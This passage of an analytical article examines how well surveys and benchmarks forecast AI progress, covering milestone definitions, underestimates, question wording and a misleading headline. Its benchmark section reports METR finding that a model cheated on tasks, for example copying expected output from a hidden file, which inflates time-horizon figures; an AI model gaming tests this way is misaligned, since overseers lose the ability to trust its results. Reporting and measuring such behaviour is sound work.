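AI companies have since announced new mathematical results by their models, but an announcement doesn't settle whether AI has reached a milestone. The theorem milestone requires the system to work "routinely and autonomously" and to decide what to prove. The unsolved-problem milestone requires that the system get no further help from people after receiving a list of problems, and that other mathematicians check the proof. Reviewers often disagree about whether a paper is good enough for a conference, so the conference-paper milestone may remain in dispute for longer. A milestone can also count as feasible even if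 no lab has tried to reach it.

The forecast probability that AI would have reached the theorem milestone was about 9%. If independent mathematicians confirmed that it had, that one surprise would be only mild evidence against a set of 39 forecasts. Several such surprises would be stronger evidence, though weaker than the same number of independent ones, since a single advance in reasoning could cause them all.

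Answer format would explain little of such a miss. If it matters as much for theorems as for HLMI, using only the fixed-probabilities answers would have put the 50% point about 16 years away instead of 22, and would have raised the estimated chance within three years only from 9% to 12%.

### Whether the errors run in one direction

Most of the errors about what AI can do are underestimates, including the forecasts for Cybench, OSWorld and LiveCodeBench Pro and the public's forecast of METR's time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that experts and superforecasters had earlier underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY. But forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, and in 2016 researchers expected AI to master Angry Birds sooner than it did.

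The list also favours underestimates of AI progress, because they show up earlier than overestimates. In 2026 anyone can see that AI has reached a milestone forecast for 2045, but nobody can know until 2045 whether another milestone forecast for that year will be late. A fair comparison would use only forecasts whose dates have passed, such as all those for the end of 2025.

Wording probably contributed to some of the errors. The revenue question gave a months-old figure of $4.7 billion as current, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times the old figure. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, which would have removed 40% of the error. Epoch AI estimates that a correct figure would have led to forecasts of about $19 billion at most, which would have removed only 22%. The rest of the error came from underestimating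 growth.

The Cybench question had a different problem because it depended on published scores, and many respondents expected companies to hide high scores that might attract regulators' attention. These respondents were partly forecasting what companies would report, so they may have underestimated AI's abilities by less than the result suggests.

Respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high", which it did. Epoch AI counts this as an underestimate, but one outcome is weak evidence that the forecast was too low, since events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten.

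Like the fixed-years format, the questions about test scores name a date and ask for a number. If people anchor on the current score, the format itself could make their forecasts too low. SWE-bench Verified doesn't fit this explanation, since the forecast was too high even though some respondents saw an outdated low score. A survey team could test the explanation by asking half of the respondents for next year's score and the other half for the year in which the score will reach a given level.

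### Relying on benchmarks instead

Since opinions are sensitive to wording, it may seem better to ignore them and measure what agents can do. But measurements also depend on definitions. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated:

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
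| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range that METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measure of the model's abilities.

The three methods measure different things. An agent told to make a program run faster might instead copy the expected output from a hidden file. An employer who wants to leave the agent unsupervised should count this as a failure. Counting it as a success shows only that the agent can pass the test. Someone who wants to know whether the agent could have done the work honestly learns little from the attempt and might discard it. Discarding such attempts left no data for GPT-5.6 Sol on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide.

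The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a larger ratio than any between the ESPAI's capability forecasts. But a factor of 24 is only about four and a half doublings, which would take roughly 18 months if time horizons double every four months and 32 months if they double every seven. Changing the answer format moved the HLMI date by much more, 17 years.

Other tests have similar problems on a smaller scale. OpenAI reported a score of about 25% for o3 on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI's own highest figure was 18.7%. OSWorld's organisers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, in the middle of the forecast period.

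Using a benchmark to forecast what agents will do in 2030 also requires extrapolating, and choosing which trend to extend takes judgement. A high score doesn't show that an agent can do the related job, either. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench problems are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real AI research. Measurements are the better evidence of what agents can do today, provided the scoring rule suits the reader's purpose. For later dates and for work that no test covers, forecasters have to add judgement, and surveys are one way to collect it.

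### Reading a headline

In a survey that Sacher and colleagues published on 16 October 2026, more than half of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. That result could easily have led to a headline like this invented one: "Most staff at leading AI lab say agents will take over their jobs by 2030".

Staff estimated how much of their current work AI in general could do, including tools that a person directs at every step, so the headline's use of "agents" is wrong. "Take over" is also wrong, because an employer may not use AI for the 80% of a job it could do, and the other 20% may be the reason the company employs a person.

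Respondents gave their views of their own jobs rather than predicting what colleagues would say. They also work for Anthropic, which sells AI, and American workers in general expected far less of AI in their own jobs, so the respondents' figure is weak evidence about jobs elsewhere.

The staff answered in August 2026, about four years before the date they were asked about. The good forecasts of 2025 test scores were made only one year ahead and covered narrower questions, so they are only limited evidence that the staff's forecast is accurate.

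"More than half" is the share of people who expect AI to reach the 80% mark, not the probability that it will. Someone who is 55% sure counts the same as someone who is 99% sure. The threshold also hides differences, since an answer of 75% counts the same as an answer of 5%. Sacher and colleagues could have asked for the year in which AI would have an even chance of doing 80% of the job. Judging by the ESPAI, that might have produced earlier dates and a larger majority, but nobody has tested it on this question.

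An accurate headline would be "Most staff at one AI company think AI will be able to do at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030". The result is also some evidence that people who work closely with AI expect rapid progress, but it doesn't show how likely they are to be right. A reader who wants to know about layoffs needs a different question answered, such as how many people the company expects to employ in 2030.
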